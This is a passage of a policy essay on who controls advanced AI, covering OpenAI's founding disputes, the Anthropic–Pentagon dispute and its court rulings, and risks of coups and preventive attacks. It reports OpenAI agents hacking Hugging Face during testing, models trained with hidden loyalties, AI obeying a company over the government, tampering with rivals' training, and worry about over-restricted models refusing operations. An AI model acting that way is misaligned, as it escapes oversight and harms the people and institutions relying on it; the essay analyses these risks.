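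Employees protested, and Altman returned after five days. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had dismissed him, lost their seats. The board had the legal right to remove its chief executive, but a company that depends on a few hundred skilled people can't easily act against their wishes. In 2017 Sutskever and Brockman had expected staff to lose this influence once AGI was near. The episode is consistent with that expectation, because AI couldn't do the employees' jobs in 2023. If AI researchers replace human ones, staff might be less able to resist a future chief executive or help a future board.

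Sutskever and Murati both left in 2024, and each has since founded an AI company.

### Musk's lawsuit and the verdict

Musk sued OpenAI in early 2024. Metz and Ghaffary (2024) report that he accused the company of straying from its mission to build responsible AI and becoming beholden to Microsoft, and that OpenAI responded by publishing emails in which he had backed its plans to become a for-profit business. The trial opened in Oakland, California, in April 2026.

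In Musk's version, he paid for a charity and his colleagues turned it into a business for their own benefit. "It's not OK to steal a charity," he told the jury. His lawyer reminded jurors that Musk had long feared what a single owner of superintelligence might do, had urged President Obama to regulate AI, and could easily have set up OpenAI as a company if he had wanted to make money. His best evidence was Brockman's private journal. According to Fortune (2026), Brockman wrote in September 2017, "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon". In November, Brockman and Altman assured Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. Brockman then wrote that Musk could correctly say they "weren't honest with him in the end", because they still wanted a for-profit company, but without him.

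OpenAI says nobody promised that it would stay a nonprofit forever. By its account, Musk accepted the need for a for-profit company, demanded to run it, left when the others refused, and sued only after he had a competing business. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) argues that Musk took Brockman's journal entries out of context. Brockman testified that he used the journal to puzzle things out and that it contained contradictory statements. OpenAI also says that it offered Musk shares in the for-profit arm several times and that he declined.

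Much of both versions can be true. The emails show that Musk was willing to abandon the pure nonprofit model and wanted initial control, and the journal suggests that his colleagues were not fully frank with him afterwards. They may have sincerely feared what he would do with AGI and also misled him.

On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted this advisory verdict. The Decoder (2026) reports that, according to the verdict form, jurors answered only the questions about timing, so they did not have to decide the merits of his claims. Local News Matters reports both sides' arguments on the deadline. Musk's lawyer said that Microsoft's first two investments were acceptable because they capped its returns, and that Musk learned only in late 2022 of a third, much larger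 deal. Microsoft's lawyer pointed out that Musk had tweeted in September 2020 that Microsoft had "captured" OpenAI.

If an organisation moves away from its mission in small steps, a donor in Musk's position who sues after the first step may be unable to prove much, and one who waits for clear proof may sue too late. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* argues that relying on private individuals is a poor way to enforce the rules for nonprofits.

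Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language legal commentary, reports that months later he had not yet formally appealed, and the court was still handling his and xAI's remaining claims that OpenAI and Microsoft made exclusive deals and discouraged investors from funding rivals. The judge has expressed doubts about these claims because she sees "fierce competition" in AI. Some of that competition exists because OpenAI's founders and staff fell out with each other.

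### How distrust multiplies competitors

The fallings-out suggest a cycle:

1. Some people come to distrust whoever seems likely to control AGI, and see no promise that would reassure them.
2. They expect somebody to build it anyway, so staying out would leave it to those they distrust.
3. They start an organisation of their own and take their knowledge with them.
4. The new organisation has little influence unless it keeps up with the leaders, so it joins the race, and its own leader becomes someone for others to distrust.

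Founders can each reason well at every step and still end up creating one more competitor. This has an advantage, since a single person is less likely to gain control when several companies are closely matched, which is roughly what OpenAI's founders wanted when they set out to challenge Google. But in the race models, more teams usually mean more danger. The one known attempt to reverse this process failed. While Altman was out as CEO in November 2023, OpenAI met with Anthropic to discuss a merger, according to Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost*.

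In April 2026, after someone threw an incendiary device at his house, Altman wrote a blog post attributing the "Shakespearean drama between the companies" to a "ring of power" effect that "makes people do crazy things". PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it* quotes the post at length. In *The Lord of the Rings*, the ring lets its owner dominate others and corrupts almost everyone who touches it. In Altman's comparison, the ring is the idea of being the one to control AGI, not AGI itself.

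Altman proposed to share the technology widely and rely on democratic systems, so that OpenAI would have a voice but not "all the power". He had a similar idea in June 2015, when he wrote to Musk that the first general AI should serve individual empowerment. PC Gamer's writer asked why an unelected executive should be a stakeholder at all if the aim was to democratise AI. Altman's account of the quarrels is convenient for someone whom former colleagues have called dishonest, because it makes them sound like the effect of a temptation that anyone would feel. Still, it matches the 2017 letter, which raised concerns about what the prospect of AGI would do to Musk and told Altman that its writers didn't understand why the title of chief executive was so important to him.

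### Money, personality and business

Ordinary motives might explain the same events. After the trial, Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, asked whether anybody really believed that love of humanity was driving any of this, and he thought the motive was power.

There is strong evidence that money was a motive. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that Brockman asked himself in his journal what would take him to $1 billion, and that he testified his stake was worth almost $30 billion. The writers of the 2017 letter admitted in it that the prospect of financial returns had driven their decisions and kept them from pushing harder on control. But they also offered to give up their shares if Musk would accept a different structure, and they lost their largest donor by refusing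 him. Money is a better explanation for OpenAI's later growth than for the break with Musk, although his departure did leave a larger share of any future company for the others.

Personality made the dispute worse. Brockman said that at a meeting in August 2017, Musk stormed around the table so angrily that Brockman feared Musk would hit him. Murati said Musk created chaos among the executives. A calmer group might have compromised. But the letter's main argument would apply to a pleasant founder too, since nobody can be sure how a person will behave once others can no longer stop them.

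Business rivalry explains the lawsuits much better than it explains the original quarrel. Musk sued after founding xAI, and in 2025 he made an unsolicited $97 billion offer for control of OpenAI, which Altman saw as an attempt to slow down a competitor. xAI also accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets by hiring its engineers. South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the case was dismissed in June 2026, and xAI has appealed. At the time of the original quarrel in 2017, though, Musk and the others were on the same side. In 2023, before any of the lawsuits, Semafor spoke to eight people familiar with the events and described a power struggle over Musk's attempted takeover.

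Founders of ordinary start-ups also fight over shares and board seats, and it is not unusual for a main funder to ask for a majority. The founders' belief in AGI seems to have made a bad compromise look more dangerous. In an ordinary company, partners can accept a domineering chief executive for a few years and leave if things go wrong. Sutskever and Brockman thought they might be giving one man power over everybody, with no way to take it back. That is probably why they could not settle the quarrel by dividing the shares differently.

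A single case is enough to show that founders who share a mission and sincerely fear dictatorship can still fail to agree on control, but not how often this happens. OpenAI may be an unusually bad example, because disputes that reach court leave thousands of pages of evidence, while those settled quietly leave very few. It also involves a few exceptionally ambitious people.

None of the founders' proposals gave the public or its government a seat on the board. But Brockman, at least, expected the government to be involved eventually. In July 2017, when Musk sent his colleagues an article about China's plans for AI, Brockman replied with a three-stage path for OpenAI. It would be a nonprofit until the end of that year, a for-profit company from 2018, and then a "Government project (when: ??)".

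## Who decides when a government and a developer disagree?

Brockman's guess that OpenAI might one day become a "Government project" did not address what would happen if the developers objected. American courts faced a version of that question in 2026. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's AI model Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to allow two uses. Claude was not superhuman, but the two sides were already arguing over who should decide what a powerful AI does.

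### The contract and the two refused uses

According to the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024 and versions made for national security work in March 2025. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Its rules for military customers were looser than its public ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision.

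In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance and on lethal weapons that Claude would control by itself. Amodei argued that AI allows new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For instance, a law that lets officials look up one record may not limit a machine that combines millions of them. He also said Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons by itself.

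Two episodes made the Pentagon more suspicious. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December that the Pentagon call them in real time if it needed an exception to the limits. Then an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in a military operation while talking to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that, according to media accounts Anthropic put before the court, the operation was the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but Michael still concluded that the company wanted a role in approving operations.

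On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. On 26 February Amodei said that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

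At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain label and barred companies that do business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. In early March Hegseth issued formal designations under two laws. On 4 March Michael, who had just written the memorandum justifying the label, emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

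### What each side got right

The Pentagon, unlike Anthropic, answers to elected officials. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but that a supplier of mission-critical AI makes operations uncertain if it keeps control over lawful uses. Suppose an operation calls on a model 1,000 times, and each time the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of mistaking the task for a forbidden one and refusing. The chance of at least one refusal is about 63%, which gives a commander good reason to worry, whatever the developer's motive for forbidding some tasks.

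The same arithmetic also supports Anthropic's position. If an autonomous weapon misidentifies one target in 1,000, the chance of at least one wrongful attack in 1,000 is also about 63%, and no person would be there to stop it. A "lawful use" limit is also weak when the law is older than the technology and the government that wants to use the technology is the first to interpret the law. Nor was Anthropic preventing the Pentagon from switching suppliers, since Amodei repeatedly offered to help it do so.

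Much therefore depends on whether the government can replace the supplier. Hegseth said he had many other suppliers, which weakens his claim that Anthropic was seizing a veto. But according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which cites CNBC, the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. In April, agencies also began using Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software vulnerabilities. If only one developer had superhuman AI, the government could not turn to a competitor, so a refusal would be much closer to a real veto. The government would then have a stronger argument for overriding the developer, and the developer's restrictions would matter more to everyone else.

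### Two rulings in one month

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts, so it sued in both California and Washington, D.C. In April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation challenged there while it considered the case. The court weighed the financial risk to one company against the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI in wartime, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

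In California, Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The government had claimed that Anthropic might disable Claude during a war, but could not explain how. Lin found that the company has no access to a model after the Pentagon installs it, cannot see what users type, and can change the model only by supplying a new one, which the Pentagon tests first. The government then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that criticised it in the press. In a memorandum, Michael had treated that criticism as increasing the risk. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

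Mondaq reports that Anthropic won four of its five claims. The exception was its argument that Trump had exceeded his powers under the Constitution.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The difference came largely from the wording of the laws:

| | Law in the California case | Law in the Washington case |
|---|---|---|
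| Name | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Feared conduct | To sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise "subvert" a system | To sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Need for a bad motive | Yes | No, according to the majority |
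| Result | Lin struck down the label | The label stands |

Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, took "manipulate" to mean roughly to arrange, operate or control. By this definition, Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. The question, he wrote, was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). He had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but they did not matter under the law. The practical reasoning is that a weapon that fails because of its maker's principles is just as bad as one that fails because an enemy tampered with it. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of over-restricted models shutting down and causing important operations to fail.

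The two courts' descriptions of Claude are compatible. Anthropic can't interfere with a model the Pentagon is already running, as Lin found, but it can decide during training what the next model will refuse. Katsas worried about training, while Michael's memorandum had emphasised interference during operations. But the majority's worry about unpredictable behaviour applies to every AI company. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That description would also fit a model from a competitor that accepts all lawful uses.

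According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Lin saw retaliation for Anthropic's speech, while the majority saw a dispute over a contract term. Both relied on the Pentagon's willingness to keep doing business with Anthropic. Lin took Michael's friendly email of 4 March as a sign that officials didn't really fear sabotage. The majority noted that the Pentagon had earlier pursued a deal despite Anthropic's years of advocacy, which suggested that it had not punished the company for its opinions.

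Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts because it comes at the end of a list about sabotage and malice. She argued that Congress wanted to protect government systems from threats such as foreign saboteurs, and that Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat" (MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). According to National Law Review, the definition might also cover a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay.

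Henderson's reading seems closer to the law's purpose, though the majority's seems to address a commander's concerns better. The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but it does not restore the government-wide ban that Lin had blocked. Neither court decided whether the government could force a company to supply AI without limits, because Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act.

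### After the ruling

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could cover every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). On 10 November, a think tank aligned with Trump urged the court to refuse, pointing to Anthropic's own statements about the threats advanced AI poses to the world (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). When a developer warns people honestly about its technology, it also gives the state a reason to take charge of that technology.

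The government filed its opposition to rehearing on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

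On the same day, Michael said on CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk, and complained that its terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management. Those terms would be broader than the two restrictions in Lin's account, and RedState reports that Anthropic has allowed Claude to be used in weapons development. Anthropic had gone public the day before at a value of almost $2 trillion. Losing a $200 million agreement did not seriously damage the company, although it says the label has cost it billions of dollars in other business.

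### Control without seizure

A government can gain power over AI companies without taking them over. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, thinks that most democracies are unlikely to seize AI companies but have already begun to nationalise AI by other means. He points to shareholdings, subsidies, government contracts, export controls and national-security vetoes. Adding the Defense Production Act gives a rough scale of pressure:

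| Method | What the state gains | American example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | Money, and votes if the shares carry them | OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government 5% | The state becomes both owner and regulator |
| Contracts | Influence over terms of use | Hegseth's order to put "any lawful use" in every AI contract | It affects only companies that want the business |
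| Export rules | A say in who may buy technology abroad, and sometimes a share of the revenue | Revenue-sharing on some chip exports | Foreign buyers may develop their own supply |
| Vetoes | The power to stop a sale or release | The September 2026 accord contains no power to block a model | Officials may use it against their critics |
| Compulsion | The product itself | Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act | Staff may resist or leave |

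Public ownership has supporters on both the left and the right. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to own half of each large AI company, and senior Trump officials have reportedly held preliminary talks about acquiring shares. Kalash argues that a small stake would let citizens share the profits and give companies some of the public legitimacy they lack. A 5% stake in a company worth $2 trillion would be worth $100 billion, or about $300 for each American.

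Kalash also warns that a government may be reluctant to investigate a company it partly owns, and that bad forms of nationalisation could turn AI into a surveillance tool. He would keep the shares in a separate public fund, limit their voting rights, and give the government no power over what the models produce. Adam Thierer rejects public ownership even with these limits. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that officials who co-own AI would have to choose which firms and uses to support, which would weaken competition and threaten free speech. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

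Government shareholding is a better way to decide who profits from AI than who directs it. Kalash's safeguards would make the state a passive investor, so its shares would not settle a dispute like the one over Claude. A stake large enough to settle it would bring back the dangers he wants to avoid.

Contracts gave the government more leverage. The Pentagon could threaten Anthropic's sales to thousands of firms that also work for the military, although the government later conceded that Hegseth had no authority to ban those firms from all dealings with Anthropic. The narrower ban that survived may still affect their private work. National Law Review notes that contractors who share staff and software between government and private work might find it simpler to drop Anthropic entirely.

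### A "morally binding" promise

On 29 September, four days after the appeals court ruled, the government took a much gentler approach to the industry as a whole. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, along with Musk and Brockman, met at the White House and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. When asked whether it was binding, Trump said "I think it's morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*.

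Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding', Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police'* describes the one-page agreement's four layers of protection:

- internal controls that monitor a model during training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- independent outside auditors or evaluators;
- a committee of the company's board that reads their reports.

The companies promised, among other things, to prevent their models from hacking into systems in unintended ways, but they face no legal penalty for breaking the promise. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, points out that the reports go to the companies' own boards, not to any public authority. The law professor Kimberlee Weatherall objected that the companies can define for themselves "what counts as safety", according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary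 artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026).

Still, the accord may be better than nothing. Arab News' *Trump hails ‘morally binding' AI self-regulation pledge* reported that Congress was almost certain not to pass an AI law before the November elections, and the accord allows some of its measures to become law later. Investors and customers may also punish a company that breaks a public promise, but a breach is harder for them to notice when only the board sees the audits.

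The accord does not cover the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Its signatories promised that models would work as intended, but did not settle whose intentions count when a military customer and a developer disagree. Three of the companies are also planning their own standards body. Görgen reports that Altman told his employees the laboratories would have to create it without the government.

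### Could a company outgrow its state?

The Pentagon had the upper hand over Anthropic because it had money, courts and other suppliers. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, describes how a developer might escape all of this. Her argument runs as follows:

1. People will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI. Software companies already use it to find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them, and police or armies may need it against intelligent drones.
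2. The leading companies are now only a few months apart, so customers can choose among similar products.
3. If AI greatly accelerates AI research, the same few months become a much larger gap in ability.
4. The leader's AI could then be so far ahead that only the leader's AI could defend against it, leaving the police and the military dependent on one company.
5. If that AI obeyed the chief executive instead of the government, it would be as if foreign double agents ran the state. The company could also keep the AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

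The argument is weakest at the last two steps. A company with a three-month lead has only three months before competitors catch up. Fearon's point about factories applies to companies as well as countries, since a laboratory that designed a superb drone would still have to build thousands of them without anyone noticing. The government could also arrest the company's executives or cut off the electricity to its data centres. These replies are much less reassuring once the company's AI already runs the police and military systems that the government would use, so the most dangerous route starts with the government choosing to buy that AI.

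A reader who commented on Cotra's article thought it much more likely that the government would partly or fully nationalise the companies. The president's staff might then control which models are released and what values they have, which would concentrate power with them instead.

### How AI could make coups easier

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, considers how a head of state, a military officer or the head of an AI company might seize power. In the past, anyone attempting this has needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse. AI that does their work would remove this obstacle.

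Suppose a coup needs ten key people, each of whom would independently go along with it 80% of the time. The chance that all ten comply is about 11%. If obedient AI replaces eight of them, the chance rises to 64%, even though the remaining two are no more willing to help than before.

Davidson and colleagues see three ways in which AI could give a small group this power:

- Leaders openly deploy AI that is loyal to them personally, for example by replacing soldiers with machines that obey only the head of state.
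- Someone secretly builds a hidden loyalty into AI that the government or the military then adopts. An AI with such a loyalty could also pass it on to the next systems it helps to build.
- A few people have sole access to AI that is exceptionally good at tasks such as planning, persuasion, weapons design and hacking.

These routes show why both sides of the Pentagon dispute had a legitimate fear. Fully autonomous weapons that accepted every order could help a president stay in office illegally, so a supplier's refusal is valuable. But if a company can train a military AI to refuse orders, its staff might also be able to train it to follow the staff's own orders. Good intentions don't remove either danger, because a later chief executive or president could use the same arrangement.

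### When one safeguard weakens another

Many proposals protect against one group by giving more power to another:

| Safeguard | What it makes harder | What it may make easier |
|---|---|---|
| Developers build limits into military AI | A president or general using it against citizens | A developer influencing the military |
| The government may direct AI to any lawful use | A private veto over defence | Abuse by leaders who interpret the law themselves |
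| The government takes over the laboratories | A company overpowering the state | A head of state gaining sole access |
| Several companies stay equally capable | Dominance by one of them | Loss of control of AI, because a close race leaves less time for safety |
| Companies keep dangerous models to themselves | Misuse by criminals | A takeover by insiders |
| Companies must sell any model they use themselves | A takeover by insiders | Misuse by criminals |

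Safeguards are better when they do not depend on trusting one group. Cotra would require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls that prevent even the chief executive from secretly changing this. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI refuse to assist with a coup no matter who asks, that auditors check models for hidden loyalties, and that militaries buy from several suppliers. With these safeguards, Anthropic would not have to win its argument with Hegseth, as long as other suppliers' models also refused clearly illegal orders.

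Deciding what the law requires is difficult. Two federal courts reached different conclusions within 30 days about the treatment of Anthropic, and a model could hardly have predicted which would prevail. A rule against helping anyone cancel an election is much easier to apply than a rule against unlawful surveillance. Hard limits therefore seem more promising for extreme cases, while courts and legislatures settle the rest.

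Somebody also has to check the training. The government would have to trust a developer that checked its own training alone, and citizens would have to trust the Pentagon if it was the only one checking. Cotra says a third party would have to verify that companies comply. The auditors in the White House accord could do some of this, but only if they reported to somebody besides the company's board.

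### Keeping the best models inside

By autumn 2026, developers were already restricting access to some models. Thierer, of the R Street Institute, recalls Anthropic's warning that Mythos was too powerful for immediate public release. According to Lin's order, the company announced in April that it would deploy the model for defensive cybersecurity, and it later gave government partners access. In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of another model, Astra 6.1, after internal tests showed that it did not meet safety standards, Arab News reported. A company that holds back a model can still use it, and might eventually keep its strongest models for internal use only.

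Caution is a reasonable motive for keeping a model internal, and a company that doubts it can stop a model from helping criminals shouldn't sell it to everyone. But internal use would give a few people exclusive access to the strongest AI, and if that AI accelerated research, their lead could grow while the public saw no change. Stricter safety requirements could have the same effect if they delayed releases but not internal use. Keeping a model internal also doesn't make it safe. Görgen writes that OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. He cites a New York Times report that employees had warned managers months earlier that the company wasn't adequately monitoring new models during testing.

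Cotra's rule that companies must sell whatever they use internally would end their exclusive access to their own models. But if staff considered a model unsafe, the company would have to either release it anyway, which might be disastrous, or stop using it and fall behind any competitor that ignored the rule. A more limited rule might give government evaluators and several independent institutions access before the public. That would reduce secrecy without giving the model to criminals, although the government would then have to be trustworthy too.

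Internal use would also weaken the Pentagon's main leverage. Contract terms and supply chain labels matter to a company that wants to sell its AI to the government or its contractors. A company that used its best model only for its own research could ignore both, as long as it had enough money from older products and investors. The government would then have to rely on new laws, voluntary disclosure or force, and it might not know how capable the model was when it chose among them.

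## Could the competition lead one state to attack another?

An American official who worries about what a company is doing with its best model can threaten its contracts or ask Congress for a law, but officials in Beijing can't do either. If they came to believe that an American laboratory was about to give the United States a permanent advantage, they would have to catch up, accept the disadvantage or try to stop the laboratory by force. When a state uses force now because it expects to be weaker later, the attack is called preventive. A rising state's promises may not prevent such an attack, because it could break them once it is stronger. This is called the commitment problem, and it doesn't indicate how likely an attack is.

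### What would push a state to attack

Two RAND researchers tried to answer that question without deciding whether AGI is really coming. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked what progress towards it would mean for peace. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's co-founders, quotes the four variables in their framework:

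- the size, speed and other features of the expected shift in power;
- how well an attack would work;
- what an attack would cost;
- how inevitable conflict with the rival seems, whether as a war or as excessive demands that the rival will make once it is stronger.

The risk of attack depends partly on speed, as in Powell's rule. A state has less reason to attack if it expects AI to spread through its rival's economy and army slowly enough to leave time to catch up.

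An attack works best if the rival's programme depends on a few sites, such as the data centres that train the largest models. But researchers and copies of a finished model could survive an attack on a data centre. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a state could eliminate a rival's AI programme, and are unsure whether cyberattacks would be enough.

An attack could do enormous damage, since the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over a rival's apparently harmless research. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think a government might do so again if it could see that its rival's AI was going through an intelligence explosion. Katzke and Futerman add that an attacker might expect a limited strike to lead only to a limited war, because the victim would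 also want to avoid a nuclear exchange.

The United States and China already suspect each other, which may make conflict seem inevitable. RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) reports that policymakers in Washington see China as their main national security challenge, while President Xi Jinping accuses the United States and its allies of "containment, suppression, and encirclement". A government that expects its rival to dictate terms as soon as it can has less to lose by acting first.

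Suppose, as an invented example, that domination by a rival would do a country 100 units of harm, that a general war would also do 100, and that any attack would do 5 through lost trade and damaged alliances. If attacking a strong rival carries a 10% risk of general war, the expected harm from attacking is 15. The expected harm avoided is 100 multiplied by the chance that AI will shift power decisively, the chance that the rival would exploit the shift, and the chance that the attack would prevent it.

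| Attacker | Chance of a decisive shift | Chance the rival exploits it | Chance the attack prevents it | Harm avoided | Cost of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leader who doubts AI's importance | 10% | 50% | 40% | 2 | 15 |
| A leader who believes in it | 80% | 75% | 40% | 24 | 15 |
| The same believer, facing a rival with dispersed data centres | 80% | 75% | 20% | 12 | 15 |
| A believer whose country already has AGI, facing a weaker rival | 80% | 75% | 70% | 42 | 10 |

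The first two leaders face the same rival with the same weapons, but only the believer attacks. In the last row, the risk of general war is 5% because the rival is weaker.

Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions. One possible reason, based on the last row of the table, is that a state that already has AGI no longer has to guess what it can do, and may have better weapons. The likelier aggressor would then be the leader, which may well be the United States. In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, urged policymakers to hold an exercise on the circumstances in which Washington might step in to block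 a Chinese AGI project, and on the methods it might use (CNAS 2026). It also recommended diplomatic channels with China, but Chinese planners will probably give more weight to the exercise.

Other experts think war is much more likely. Patell and Guest place Burdette and his co-authors at the low end of expert opinion on preventive conflict, and the researchers who proposed MAIM, discussed below, at the high end. There are no past AGI races from which to calculate the odds, so the direction of the RAND findings deserves more trust than the estimate that the risk is "low".

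### Why leaders' beliefs matter so much

Burdette and Demelash found the danger of an attack greatest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last. Such leaders might attack if they thought force could save them without starting a general war.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes similar results from RAND's exercises on AGI. Participants who thought AGI would give the first country to get it an advantage wanted a more aggressive response from the US government. That response would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures, which exist partly to catch mistakes. People may be bolder in an exercise than in office, so this is modest evidence of how real leaders would act.

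Clark describes the resulting dilemma for people who advise governments. Telling leaders how powerful AI may become makes an attack more likely, but saying little means hoping that powerful machines will somehow create stability when they arrive. Saying little seems the worse choice. Complacency might make preventive war less likely, but Rendall and colleagues warn that it may also lead states to underestimate the risk of AI escaping control. Leaders who had never thought about the subject might also panic if their spies reported that a rival's AI was improving itself.

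Developers influence foreign leaders' beliefs too, whether or not they mean to. Katzke and Futerman cite Dario Amodei's argument that advanced AI should be used to achieve "robust military superiority", leading to an "eternal 1991". In 1991 the Soviet Union broke up, leaving the United States without an equal. Amodei hoped for a lasting victory for democracy, but the leaders of China's Communist Party could read the phrase as a plan to end their rule.

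### The threat of mutual sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argue that states will not wait to find out what a rival intends, because its superintelligence project threatens them whether or not it keeps control of the AI. The rival could use an AI it controls to dominate them, and an AI it loses control of could destroy them. A careful developer reduces only the risk of losing control, and might increase the risk of domination by succeeding.

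They therefore expect states to sabotage any rival's bid for sole dominance, and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name imitates mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, the threat is to break the AI project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and colleagues describe increasingly severe steps:

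1. Spies learn what the rival is building and where.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly tamper with the training data, the model or the training process, so that the finished AI performs badly.
3. Hackers openly attack the cooling systems of data centres or the power stations that supply them.
4. The military strikes the data centres physically, though Hendrycks and colleagues think this will probably be unnecessary.
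5. In desperate circumstances, the state threatens targets unrelated to AI or begins wider hostilities.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivalry will produce this situation without a treaty, but that states must work to keep it stable. They say each side should know which acts of sabotage the other would consider, so that it doesn't mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. States should build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people. They should discuss which kinds of AI development they would not tolerate, and develop ways to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs ordinary consumer services. They should also keep large stocks of AI chips away from rogue states and terrorists, who might not respond to threats as other states would.

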